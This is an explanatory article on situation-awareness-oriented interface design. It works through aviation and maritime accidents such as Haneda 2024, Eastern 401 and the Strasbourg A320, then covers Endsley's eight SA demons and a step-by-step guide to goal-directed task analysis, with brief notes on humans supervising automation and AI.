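# Designing for situation awareness: goal-directed task analysis, design principles and the supervision of AI systems

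## Situation awareness as a goal of interface design

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's perception of the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension of their meaning and projection of their near future. The term came from military aviation. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, now apply the concept to air traffic control, power plants, hospitals, ships and many other settings where people follow events through a display. Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed a method for designing interfaces to support SA, called SA-oriented design. The designer works out what an operator needs to know, arranges displays, alarms and automation to supply it, and then tests whether operators know it.

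That last step matters because an operator can have every relevant fact on a screen and still misread the situation, as an air traffic controller in Tokyo did in 2024.

### The Haneda collision

On the evening of January 2, 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Haneda airport and hit a Japan Coast Guard turboprop that had stopped on the same runway. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died. All 379 on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) gives a timeline precise enough to trace what one controller knew and when.

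The runway controller cleared the A350 to land at 17:44:56. At 17:45:14 the controller told the coast guard crew they were "number one" and should taxi to holding point C5, where aircraft wait short of the runway. The crew read this back correctly, but the captain took it as permission to enter the runway, and at 17:46:13 the aircraft crossed the marking that separates taxiway from runway. Seven seconds later the tower's monitoring system detected the conflict, and on the controller's screen the runway turned yellow and the labels of the two aircraft changed color. The warning stayed on the screen until 17:47:28, a second after the collision. It made no sound, and the controller did not notice it.

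The controller was busy throughout. At 17:46:11 a colleague at the radar facility, which handles aircraft before they reach the tower's control, asked for tighter spacing between arrivals due in about 15 minutes. The controller checked the number of upcoming departures on the same screen that displays the runway warning, and refused. The controller then turned to the approaching A350, noticed an aircraft stopped behind another on the taxiway, remembered a wingtip collision at Haneda the previous June, and thought about asking the one in front to move up. At 17:47:12 the departure coordinator at the radar facility asked over the intercom what was happening to the A350. On a screen showing the airport surface, the coordinator had seen the coast guard aircraft apparently entering the runway, and wondered whether the airliner was about to abandon its landing. The controller saw a normal approach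 and did not understand why the coordinator was asking. At 17:47:22, five seconds before the impact, the controller told the next arrival to slow down to leave room for the coast guard aircraft to take off.

The screen explains only part of the accident. The coast guard crew misunderstood an instruction, and the A350's crew did not recognize the aircraft ahead until just before they hit it. In a 2026 paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Japan described the investigation as still ongoing. But the 67 seconds between warning and collision pose a fairly exact design problem, because the data were correct, current and in front of the person who needed them.

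### The three levels

Endsley's definition divides situation awareness into three levels that everyday talk of "being aware" does not distinguish. Perception (Level 1) is noticing the elements that matter. Comprehension (Level 2) is understanding what those elements together mean for the person's goals. Projection (Level 3) is anticipating what will happen next, early enough to act on it.

At Haneda the failure began at Level 1. The controller did not perceive that the coast guard aircraft had moved past its holding point, and this error affected the higher levels of awareness. The controller had projected that the coast guard aircraft would depart between two landings, the second arrival would slow down to make space, and a faster departure would follow. This planning was careful and sound in itself, but it relied on a false belief about where the coast guard aircraft was. The coordinator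 had perceived the aircraft on the runway but wrongly concluded that the tower might be sending the airliner around.

A shipping accident shows a failure that is more clearly at Level 2. On November 7, 2007, the container ship Cosco Busan left Oakland in dense fog, guided by a harbor pilot, a local navigator who advises a ship's captain. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage from the ship's recorder. According to its report, *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan* (2009), the pilot saw two red triangles on the electronic chart where the route met the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, and asked the captain what they were. "This is on bridge," the captain replied. The pilot thought they marked the center of the 2,200-foot span he meant to pass under, and steered for them. The triangles were the standard symbols for buoys, and these buoys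 were on either side of a bridge tower. The ship struck the tower's protective fender at 08:30 and spilled about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil.

The table sets out what each operator needed to know at the critical moment.

| Level | Tower controller at Haneda | Harbor pilot on the Cosco Busan |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | The coast guard aircraft is past its holding point | Two red triangles lie on the chart at the bridge |
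| 2, comprehension | An aircraft occupies the runway on which another has clearance to land | The triangles are buoys beside a tower |
| 3, projection | The two will meet in about a minute | The ship's present track ends at the tower |

The pilot had the information in the top row but not in the other two. He was also missing some Level 1 information. A radar beacon marked the true center of the span, and he said afterwards that he had not seen its signal, although it appears in the recorded radar images.

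In its summary of the case, the NTSB names the pilot's use of impairing prescription medications as the first cause, followed by poor communication between pilot and captain and the captain's ineffective oversight. The board did not blame the chart, whose symbols it found standard, and it ruled out the navigation systems as a cause. "Lost awareness" describes what went wrong in someone's head, but a designer still has to ask whether a better display would have changed it. It might not have for a pilot with impaired judgment.

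### Attention, memory and mental models

Much of the reason someone fails to see a yellow runway is that people can attend to only a little at once. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, keeps only a handful of items and loses them within seconds unless the person rehearses them. The Haneda controller was handling five aircraft, with two more mixed into the same taxiway queue under a colleague's control, and had to remember their order and spacing while answering calls.

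Experienced people get around this limit with mental models. A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, used to interpret and predict its behavior. A controller who knows how heavy jets disturb the air behind them does not have to work out why a light aircraft should stay well behind one. Good mental models therefore let people reach Levels 2 and 3 quickly and with little effort, and also help them know where to look.

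A mental model can also mislead, because people more readily perceive what it predicts and tend to fit ambiguous evidence into it. The coast guard captain was about to fly relief supplies out after an earthquake and believed that the controllers knew this and were giving the flight priority. Other aircraft were heading for the runway entrance at C1, so an instruction to use the nearer entrance at C5 seemed to fit that belief. The captain later remembered hearing "line up and wait", the phrase that permits an aircraft to enter the runway, but the controller had said to taxi to the holding point. Expectation may have contributed to this misunderstanding, although the Japan Transport Safety Board had not finished analysing it when it published the interim report.

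Endsley's account also depends on a distinction between goal-driven and data-driven attention. When attention is goal-driven, a person's current goal determines where they look and what information they take in. When it is data-driven, something in the surroundings, such as a flash, a movement or a voice, draws their attention regardless of what they are doing. People need to alternate between the two. If they attend only to the current goal, they work efficiently but miss events that should change the goal, and if they follow every flash and beep, they make little progress on their task.

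The Haneda timeline illustrates both goal-driven and data-driven attention. The controller looked at the surface screen at about the moment the coast guard aircraft crossed the line, but was checking departures a quarter of an hour ahead. As is normal with goal-driven attention, the controller took in the information they were looking for. The color change was supposed to trigger data-driven attention, but it was too weak. The controller did hear a voice on the intercom, since sound reaches people whichever way they are facing, but the message was unclear.

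An audible alarm is one possible remedy, and the tower at Chitose, which Japan's defense ministry runs, had used a three-stage one on a similar system since 2013. But an alarm may only annoy people who have learned to discount the warnings. The Haneda controllers also complained that their system often displayed warnings when no real conflict existed, and they had stopped relying on it.

### Designing from the sensor or from the goal

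In technology-centered design, each sensor or subsystem gets its own display. When a ship is fitted with radar, a radar screen is added to the bridge. An electronic chart and a system for identifying other vessels later add their own screens or panels. Engineers find this natural because the interface follows the layout of the equipment. But the operator has to combine the information from these displays in working memory, which is their scarcest resource.

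The Cosco Busan shows how this can go wrong even when every reading is accurate. About three minutes before the impact, the harbor's traffic service radioed the pilot that its display had him "on a 235 heading", roughly southwest. The pilot was turning the ship to 280 degrees, a little north of west, and could not reconcile the two figures. The display showed the ship's course over ground, the direction in which it was actually traveling, but the operator had called it a heading, which is the direction in which the bow points. The two can differ widely in a turn or a current. The pilot needed to know whether the ship would pass between the towers, and he had to work that out from separate sources while giving rudder orders.

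*Designing for Situation Awareness*, Endsley and Jones's handbook of the method, addresses this gap between disorganized low-level data and what a decision maker has to know. The designer starts with the operator's goals, identifies the decisions each goal involves, and only then decides what the screen should contain. For a harbor pilot, the goal might be to pass safely under the bridge, and the display would show the ship's predicted path and the towers together.

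An interface for SA has to support the current goal while showing enough of the wider situation for the user to see when another goal has become more urgent. At 17:46 the Haneda controller was dealing with a question about future arrivals, and a display limited to what that task required would have left out the runway.

The choice of starting point matters more in supervisory control, where a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell used the term in the 1960s for people directing remote manipulator arms, and it now covers much of the work in power plants, highly automated cockpits and drone control stations. A supervisor often sees the process only through the interface, and so is likely to be unaware of whatever the interface leaves out. The supervisor also needs mental models of both the process and the automation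 that runs it. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, describe interviews that Cai and colleagues held with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. To work well with the network, the pathologists had to find out what it did well and where it tended to fail. They also asked what its designers had meant it to do and what kind of data they had trained it on. A display showing only the network's output would not have given them any of this information.

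### The three stages of SA-oriented design

SA Technologies' *Design*, a page from the consulting firm that Endsley heads, divides the design process into requirements analysis, design principles and measurement. The runway warning at Haneda illustrates what each involves.

Requirements analysis establishes what the operator has to perceive, understand and anticipate. Analysts use goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), which relies on interviews to break a job into goals, decisions and the information required for each decision. They state the situation awareness (SA) requirements without reference to technology. For example, an operator may need to know whether the runway will be clear when the arriving aircraft reaches it. A yellow runway symbol is one possible way to meet that requirement, and writing the symbol into the requirements would keep the team from looking for better ones.

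The design principles, of which the firm counts more than 50, guide the step from requirements to an interface. They cover topics such as how to group information, what to make prominent, how to present uncertainty, and how much to automate. Many address what Endsley calls SA demons, eight recurring factors that undermine awareness. The principles narrow the designer's choices without settling them. For example, a principle that urgent events should be prominent would be a reason to avoid a silent color change, but the designer could not use it to work out how many false warnings a controller will tolerate before ignoring them all.

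Designers check an interface by measuring operators' situation awareness while they work, usually in a simulator. In Endsley's technique, SAGAT, the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks operators about the situation they were just handling. In a tower simulator, the question could be which aircraft are on the runway.

The Haneda system shows why teams should not skip measurement, even under pressure. Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau introduced it specifically to support controllers' situational awareness visually, and it had been in service at Haneda since fiscal 2010. When the Japan Transport Safety Board took statements after the accident, all three tower controllers whose views it reports said that the system did not provide this support. The system worked, but its users disregarded it, and the tower had no rules on how to respond to a warning and no formal training on the system.

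### How the method developed

Endsley published the three-part definition in 1988. In 1995 she published a full model in the journal *Human Factors* that linked the three levels to attention, working memory, mental models and goals, which gave designers a basis for their work. In 2003, *Designing for Situation Awareness*, by Endsley, Bolte and Jones, brought together design guidance that had been scattered across different sources. The second edition, by Endsley and Jones in 2012, set out 50 design principles and added chapters on training and unmanned vehicles.

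The third edition of *Designing for Situation Awareness* (Endsley and Jones, 2025) adds a part on particular fields, including driving, healthcare and augmented reality. It also renames the 2012 chapter "Automation and Situation Awareness" to "Automation, AI and Situation Awareness". Endsley's firm sells design work based on the method and describes GDTA as "a proven methodology", so independent tests are better evidence of the method's success than the firm's own account.

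The three-level model has rivals, including theories that attribute awareness to a whole system of people and equipment rather than to one person. The design method can be judged by whether its interfaces help operators understand their situation better, and act better on that understanding, than they did before.

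## Eight common causes of lost awareness and how to find them in an interface

Endsley's eight SA demons are ways people lose track of a situation that their equipment could have shown them. The 2003 handbook popularized the name, but much of the content is older. In the 1995 paper on the three-level model, Endsley already discussed how design features, workload, stress, system complexity and automation affect awareness. The eight below come from the 2003 and 2012 editions, and the 2025 edition by Endsley and Jones keeps a chapter on the demons.

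A reviewer can use the list as a checklist for an existing system. One way is to pick a demanding scenario, go through it at the interface with someone who does the job, and check each step for signs like these.

| SA demon | Levels it mainly damages | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional tunneling | 1 | Working on one problem hides the overview or turns the user away from it |
| Requisite memory trap | 1 and 2 | Users keep paper notes or repeat values to themselves while changing screens |
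| Workload and other stressors | 1 and 2 | The interface demands the most input when the most is happening |
| Data overload | 1 | Users skip whole pages of data or clear them unread |
| Misplaced salience | 1 | The most eye-catching item on an ordinary day needs no action |
| Complexity creep | 1, 2 and 3 | Experienced users cannot predict what a feature will do |
| Errant mental models | 2 and 3 | The same control or number means different things at different times |
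| Out-of-the-loop syndrome | 1 and 2 | Users cannot say what the automation is doing at the moment |

Data overload occurs when data arrives too fast, or in too poor a form, for a person to take in and interpret. Organizing the data better can sometimes fix this without removing any of it. Misplaced salience occurs when sights or sounds draw attention to something less important at the expense of something more important, such as when a screen shows routine values in red. Out-of-the-loop syndrome, also called the out-of-the-loop problem, occurs when a person monitoring automation becomes less able to notice that it has failed and take over. It tends to show only when the automation fails, which may be rare.

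### Attentional tunneling

Attentional tunneling happens when a person fixes on one source of information and stops scanning the others. It damages Level 1, perception, and therefore the later levels, because people cannot understand or project what they never perceived. People also have trouble noticing their own tunneling, because once they stop scanning, they see nothing to suggest that they should start again.

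The standard example is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401. As the aircraft approached Miami on the night of December 29, 1972, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked did not come on. The crew broke off the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) reconstructs the next events from the flight recorders. At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer took out the light's lens assembly and jammed it while putting it back. The captain sent the second officer to a compartment below the cockpit to check the wheel by eye, and spent more than two minutes discussing the lens with the first officer. An airline mechanic riding in the cockpit later went down to help.

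The aircraft was descending for much of this time. At 23:40:38 a chime sounded for half a second to warn that it had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned the chime or corrected the descent. A minute later the approach controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on the radar display and asked how things were "comin' along out there". The display sometimes showed wrong altitudes for a few sweeps, and when the crew calmly asked to turn back, the controller concluded that they were in no immediate danger. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the Everglades. The crash killed 101 people, including two who died of their injuries more than a week later. The investigators found no faults in the aircraft other than the two failed bulbs in the light.

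All the instruments that showed the descent were working and within the pilots' view. NTSB investigators found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor those instruments during the last four minutes, and that the captain had not made sure one pilot was always watching the flight.

Tunneling can occur even when the neglected event is directly in front of the person. In a NASA experiment reported in *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980), eight airline pilots flew approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, in poor visibility and turbulence. Each pilot flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. A head-up display projects flight data onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, so the pilot can read it while looking out of the window. On some approaches, an unexpected obstacle stood on the runway. Pilots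 took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to it with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds with conventional instruments. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the head-up display.

The same display helped the pilots hold their flight path more accurately, so anyone who measured only flying would have judged it a clear success. Eight pilots are too few to estimate how often crews would miss an obstacle in service, and some of the delay may have come from symbols obscuring the view. But the result fits a large body of research on inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known example, by Simons and Chabris (1999), about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

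The usual remedy is to keep an overview of the whole situation visible while the user works on a detail. This is harder in a room with many screens. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), a study of military command displays, notes that some screens may be completely outside the commander's field of view. A reviewer can sit in the user's chair, open the window for a typical fault, and check what is no longer visible. Another remedy, suggested by Flight 401, lies outside the interface and is to assign one person to watch everything else.

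### The requisite memory trap

A requisite memory trap occurs when users must hold information in working memory to do their job. It damages Level 1 awareness when a person forgets something they had perceived, and Level 2 when too little memory is left to combine the pieces. Air traffic controllers are especially exposed to this trap. They call their understanding of the traffic "the big picture" and, according to the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), assemble it from radar displays, radio messages, paper printouts and the occasional telephone call. They have to keep the picture in memory because none of these sources contains all of it.

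On the evening of February 1, 1991, a tower controller at Los Angeles told a commuter aircraft to wait on a runway for takeoff. The controller became busy with other aircraft, forgot the commuter aircraft, and cleared a Boeing 737 to land on the same runway. The collision killed 35 people. The lights around the terminals made that part of the runway hard to see in the dark, and the controller depended on memory to know that the commuter aircraft was there. The investigators put much of the blame on the tower's management and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose procedures provided no backup if one controller lost track of an aircraft.

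The remedy is to display what the user would otherwise have to remember, for example with a marker that stays beside an occupied runway until the aircraft leaves. Reviewers can find these items by looking for homemade memory aids, such as a sticky note on a monitor, which usually records something the designers left out. Displaying the item is not always enough, though. Haneda's tower had a display that marked the runway conflict, but it did not help a controller whose attention was on other traffic.

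### Stressors and the Strasbourg approach

Endsley groups workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors, such as noise, under one heading because they all narrow what a person looks at, which damages Level 1, and take up working memory, which damages Level 2. *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, a study of patient monitoring by anesthesia staff, adds that people under high workload are prone to premature closure, meaning they rush a decision before considering everything relevant.

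Fatigue also makes people slower to change their approach. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which van der Linden and colleagues tired some participants with a mentally demanding task and then asked them to sort cards by hidden rules that kept changing. The tired participants took longer to adapt when a rule changed. In a study by Krishnan and colleagues, people doing simulated air traffic control became significantly slower after about 60 minutes. Someone who is slow to abandon an old rule may also be slow to see that a situation has changed, although slowness is not the same as lost awareness.

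Workload built up at the wrong moment before an Air Inter Airbus A320 accident near Strasbourg on the evening of January 20, 1992. As the aircraft neared the airport, the crew changed their planned approach late to avoid a delay. According to the French investigators' conclusions, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew then let the controller guide them by radar, relaxed their attention and did not prepare early enough for landing. The guidance left them off the approach path, and they faced "a sudden workload peak" when they had to correct their course sideways, configure the aircraft and start the descent.

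To find peaks in workload, a reviewer can draw a timeline of a difficult scenario and mark every point where the interface prompts the user for input. The designer can then move setup work to quieter moments or reduce the number of steps. These changes do little to reduce fatigue, which mostly calls for shorter shifts and better rosters.

### Errant mental models and mode errors

The Strasbourg crew then probably made a mode error, which is an action that would be right in one mode of a system but is carried out while the system is in another. Mode errors are a common result of an errant mental model, a wrong understanding of how a system works or what state it is in. Such models damage Levels 2 and 3 because the person misreads correct data and then projects from that misreading.

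The A320's autopilot could descend at an angle or at a vertical speed. Pilots entered both values with the same knob, read them in the same window, and switched between the two modes by pushing a button. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The crew had discussed an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate, and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

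The investigators called a misunderstanding of the mode, or an error in setting the value, "quite probable". They thought a fault in the control unit was very improbable but could not exclude it. The mode error is therefore the best explanation of the crash, but it is not an established fact. The captain was experienced but fairly new to this aircraft. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records 8,806 flying hours, 162 of them on the A320.

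The cockpit showed which mode was active, both beside the number and on the main flight display. Regulators had imposed a special condition requiring the aircraft to indicate the active mode by something better than a button's position. This was not enough, perhaps because people seldom check a label when the number beside it looks like the one they expect. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes a general pattern in which a pilot keeps fitting new events into the current mental model until one of them shows, disconcertingly, that the model is false. About 30 seconds into the descent, with some 15 seconds left, the captain remarked on the need to watch it.

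After the accident, Airbus added two zeros to the display, so the same vertical speed now reads "-3300". Pilots can now tell the modes apart by the number they are already looking at, which is the usual remedy. Designers can also remove modes. To find mode problems, a reviewer can list every control and readout whose meaning depends on a mode, and can stop a user mid-task to ask what the system will do next. A confident wrong answer is strong evidence that the user has an errant mental model.

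### Complexity creep

Wrong mental models become more likely as a system gains features, which Endsley calls complexity creep. Each feature may be useful, but it also adds conditions and exceptions, until users can no longer keep an accurate model of the whole system. Complexity creep damages all three levels of situation awareness, because people take longer to find information, misunderstand what they find, and cannot predict what the system will do. The effect on projection is perhaps the most serious. In a talk reported in the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Complexity Decreases Situation Awareness, Increases Human Error*, Endsley said that people without a solid mental model will not be good at projecting outcomes, and that introducing automation is one source of inadequate models.

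Flight 401's autopilot is a good example. On most settings, the pilot chose a value and the autopilot flew to it. The aircraft, then a new type, also had a mode called control wheel steering, in which the autopilot held the aircraft's attitude and the pilot could change it with a light push on the control wheel. Pilots could use altitude hold with either method. But a push of 15 to 20 pounds on the wheel switched altitude hold off without moving the main autopilot lever or triggering a disconnection warning. The only signs were that one light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared. The investigators thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel while turning to speak to the second officer.

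The two autopilot computers also needed different amounts of force to switch off altitude hold. With one of them in use, a push between the two values would have switched it off while the first officer's panel still showed it as on. The investigators concluded that the crew had probably been using the other computer and that the mismatch was not critical, but few pilots could be expected to remember such an exception. Eastern's procedures also forbade pilots to use control wheel steering, so they had little chance to learn how it behaved. The investigators found that the crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude.

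Complexity is hard to see in a demonstration, where someone who knows the system shows its features one at a time. A reviewer will learn more by asking experienced users which features they avoid, and by checking what the interface shows when a function switches itself off, since users can easily miss a light going out. The most direct remedy is to leave features out, which is difficult when customers ask for them. Making similar functions behave the same way also helps, because users then have fewer rules to learn.

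### How one cause leads to another

The demons usually occur together. At Strasbourg, a workload peak came just before the probable mode error, and both pilots were concentrating on the aircraft's sideways position and neither checked its descent. The pilots were also strangers who communicated poorly and left out required callouts, and the list doesn't cover these problems.

*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a similar chain for people who defend computer networks with the help of AI. A stream of machine-generated alerts overloads the operator, whose attention narrows and who then misses genuine alerts at the edge of the display. The load also fills working memory, so the operator cannot connect a slow series of medium-severity alerts from different parts of the network. Eventually the operator either abandons the display or approves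 whatever proposals appear on it. In Endsley's terms, data overload has led to tunneling, a memory trap and something close to the out-of-the-loop problem.

Because the causes are connected, fixing one can make another worse. Flight 401's captain sensibly engaged the autopilot to reduce workload, but this made it easier for everyone to stop watching the altitude. Moving rarely used data to a second page reduces clutter, but the user then has to remember the data, or at least that it exists. The A320's two-digit readout took up less room than a four-digit one, but it left pilots to keep track of the units.

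*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) uses four of the demons to check the design of drone interfaces: information overload, errant mental models, misplaced salience and attentional tunneling. It describes a tension between explaining a drone's decisions in detail and keeping the supervisor aware of the whole mission. A good explanation may correct a mental model while drawing the supervisor's attention away from the other drones. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that extra data could overload people who remotely assist self-driving vehicles, and that a shift with very few calls could make them less vigilant.

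A loud warning might break a user's tunneling, but when every device has one, users may miss the critical alarms. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* reports that noise in intensive care units regularly exceeds safe levels and can mask critical alarms. After fixing one item on the checklist, a reviewer therefore needs to check the other seven again.

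### How far to trust the catalog

Endsley and colleagues compiled the list from accidents and from research on attention and memory. It is most useful as a set of prompts for reviewers, because it does not specify how many items a user can safely be expected to remember or how many modes are too many. It also does not rank problems by severity, so a harmless problem and a potentially fatal one each count as one finding. Almost any complex interface will show some sign of all eight causes, so the reviewer has to decide which ones matter by asking what would happen if a user lost track at that point.

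The categories also overlap. Researchers tried to sort 535 British marine accident reports by demon, using keyword searches and manual checks. Searches for complexity creep kept returning cases of errant mental models, because the two share so much vocabulary. Fatigue and other stressors, errant mental models and attentional tunneling came up most often. The researchers found no cases of the memory trap, misplaced salience or complexity creep. This probably reflects how accidents are reported more than what happens on ships. Investigators routinely ask how long a watchkeeper had been awake, but may never ask what the watchkeeper had to remember.

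A more fundamental objection is to the idea of lost awareness itself. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that the explanation could become circular. An investigator infers from a mistake that the operator had lost awareness, then uses that loss to explain the mistake. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has added that the phrase often expresses hindsight. Someone who knows that an aircraft crashed also knows which instrument mattered and can easily list what the crew should have noticed. The crew were aware of something throughout, and "loss of SA" does not explain why it made sense to them.

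Endsley replies that experimenters can measure awareness separately from performance. In SAGAT, operators answer questions in the middle of a scenario, before anyone knows how it will end. Awareness and performance are different things, because operators sometimes make bad decisions despite good awareness or succeed by luck despite poor awareness. Endsley also thinks lost awareness itself needs explaining, and the demons are possible explanations.

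This answers the charge of circularity for experiments, but it is less help with accidents, where nobody paused the action to ask people what they believed. Some accidents leave independent evidence of those beliefs. Five seconds before Flight 401 hit the ground, the first officer asked, "We're still at two thousand, right?" His question is evidence of a false belief about altitude that doesn't depend on the crash. The Strasbourg investigators had no comparable remark about the autopilot's mode and had to work backwards from the flight path. A reviewer can apply the same standard to an interface by recording a demon only when a user's words or actions reveal a false belief, and treating everything else on the checklist as a suspicion to test.

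## Carrying out a goal-directed task analysis, step by step

Goal-directed task analysis (GDTA) charts an operator's goals, decisions and SA requirements. It shows what operators need to know, which a reviewer can't learn just by finding one of Endsley's SA demons in an interface. Debra Jones and Endsley set out the procedure in eight steps in their section of Robert Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005), a manual of methods for studying expert work. The steps are simple, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a goal, a decision or a requirement.

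### What the finished chart contains

The chart starts with one overall goal, such as "Plan and Execute the Mission", which Jones and Endsley give for an army operations officer. Below it are typically three to six main goals, numbered 1.0, 2.0 and so on. Each main goal has subgoals, numbered 1.1, 1.2 and so on, which in complicated jobs have further subgoals of their own. The numbers only help people find their place during a discussion. They don't show order or priority, because people in fast-moving jobs switch between goals and change their priorities as events unfold.

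Each subgoal has one or more decisions under it, written as questions, and each decision has its SA requirements. Analysts indent the requirements by level, with projections (Level 3) at the top, then comprehension (Level 2), then basic data (Level 1). For example, one subgoal of an army intelligence officer is to determine whether the available assets can collect the information the commander needs. One decision under it is whether the officer can deploy the assets safely. The requirements begin with the projected safety of the deployment and go down to data such as terrain, weather and radio range.

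Some groups of requirements recur throughout a chart. The analyst can define such a group once, as a named "callout", and refer to it by name elsewhere. The intelligence officer's "Weather" callout has more than 20 entries, including icing, tides, moon phases and sandstorms. Callouts keep the chart short and consistent, and spare experts from discussing the same list at every subgoal. But they don't show which entries matter to a particular decision, a drawback that Jones and Endsley don't mention. For example, a designer who finds "Weather" under a decision about hiding equipment can't tell whether that decision depends on the tides.

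The requirements describe what the operator would ideally know, even if no existing equipment can provide it. If analysts listed only what the present system supplies, its gaps would carry over into the next one. The requirements also leave out how operators get the information, since this varies between operators and changes with technology.

### Preparation and first interviews

Step 1 is to review the domain. The analyst reads job descriptions, manuals and performance standards to learn roughly what the job involves and the terms its practitioners use. This preparation makes the interviews go more smoothly and helps experts take the interviewer seriously. However, the analyst may also form a theory about the operator's goals and then listen only for confirmation of it.

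Documents also omit much of what experts know. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of a downtown building she could see below the fog. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, she expected pilots to stay on the ground until after lunch. A formal procedure probably wouldn't include this rule, so an analyst could learn it only from her. The analyst would then have to translate it into requirements, because counting floors is a way of getting information and doesn't belong in the chart. The requirements here are the present height of the fog and the time when aircraft will be able to take off.

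Step 2 is the first round of interviews. Jones and Endsley advise interviewing each expert alone where possible, because in a group the most talkative person can dominate, and people who disagree about the job's goals may not say so. The interviewers explain the purpose, ask about the expert's experience, and then ask what overall goals the job involves. They write down follow-up questions as they think of them, or they will probably forget them.

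Two interviewers work better than one. While one asks questions, the other can check the notes for gaps, which wastes less of the expert's time. Afterwards, they can build the chart together from a conversation both heard. A session should last no more than about two hours, and the team should schedule only a few a day, because interviewers get tired and need time to update the chart before seeing the next expert.

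Asking someone to list their goals is a rather abstract way to begin. Elsewhere in the manual, Hoffman reports that questions about a specific experience are more effective than questions about how someone typically reasons. In his template for discussing a recent case, the interviewer asks what goals the person had, what they did step by step, and what information they used for each judgment. An interviewer can use the same questions when an expert's account of the job starts to sound like the official description.

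### From notes to goals, decisions and requirements

In step 3, the team builds a preliminary goal hierarchy. One way is to sort the interview notes into categories, starting a new page for each, and see which categories look like goals. Jones and Endsley warn against spending too long on this first version, because the team will add, remove and rearrange goals after later interviews. At this stage, the hierarchy mainly helps the team decide what to ask next.

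The most important rule is to distinguish goals, which usually stay the same when the equipment changes, from tasks, which depend on the equipment. Pilots navigate very differently in automated and non-automated cockpits, but in both they need to know their position and how far off course they are. When an expert mentions a task, such as filling out a report or calling a coworker, the analyst should ask what it achieves. For example, an air traffic controller might say, "I call the radar facility," when the goal is to keep arriving aircraft far enough apart.

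Step 4 adds decisions and requirements. A decision in a GDTA is a question that people can answer only by combining pieces of information. Yes-or-no questions usually don't qualify, because they reveal little about what the operator has to work out. Jones and Endsley reject a question about whether the commander has all the necessary information on the enemy's possible actions, but accept one about how those actions will affect friendly objectives. For the tower at Haneda, "How will traffic on and near the runway affect the next landing?" would be a better decision than "Is the runway clear?", because it would lead an analyst to ask about aircraft at the holding points, their movements and the speed of the arriving aircraft. If a question asks for only one fact, the analyst should list that fact as a requirement.

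The rule is less strict than it sounds. In Jones and Endsley's own chart, the intelligence officer's decision is "Can I safely deploy my assets?" The grammar of the question probably matters less than whether answering it requires an assessment.

To find the requirements for a decision, analysts probe in two directions. Experts often start with raw data, so analysts ask what the data is for. For example, a pilot may say they need altitude, airspeed and pitch. When asked why they need altitude, the pilot explains that they use it to judge how far the aircraft is from its assigned altitude and from the ground. Both distances are Level 2 requirements. Flight 401's altimeters were working, but its crew did not realize how far they had dropped below their chosen altitude.

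Other experts start with a judgment and leave out the data behind it. An officer may say, "I need to know the enemy strengths." The analyst then asks what the officer needs to know about the enemy to determine them. The answers might include the number of soldiers, their weapons and their location, which are Level 1 requirements. Analysts should also listen for predictions, because experts may mention them only in passing. An officer who asks "Where will the enemy strike next?" needs a projection, while "Where is everyone?" can be answered with the location of troops.

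Each entry has to be specific enough for someone who missed the interview to understand it. "Assets", for example, should be "friendly assets" or "enemy assets". Manuals can help fill gaps at this stage, but they mostly describe procedures, so the analyst has to work out what information each procedure is meant to provide.

### Review, revision and validation

Step 5 is to take the draft back to experts. The interviewer first shows them the goal hierarchy and asks whether any goals are missing, then discusses one section in detail. Two useful questions are "What else do you need to know to assess this?" and "How does this piece of data help you answer this question?" Showing experts the whole chart at once tends to overwhelm them, and they contribute less.

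In step 6, the team revises the chart. If several experts treat a minor goal as an important part of the job, it may need to move up. If two goals are nearly the same, the team can combine them, as long as it keeps all their requirements. Planning and replanning, for instance, can usually be branches of one main goal. The team should finish a clean copy before the next interview, because crossings-out and scribbled notes confuse people who weren't there when someone made them.

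Step 7 is to repeat the interviews and revisions until the chart is comprehensive. Jones and Endsley say the whole process commonly takes three to ten sessions, depending on how complex the job is.

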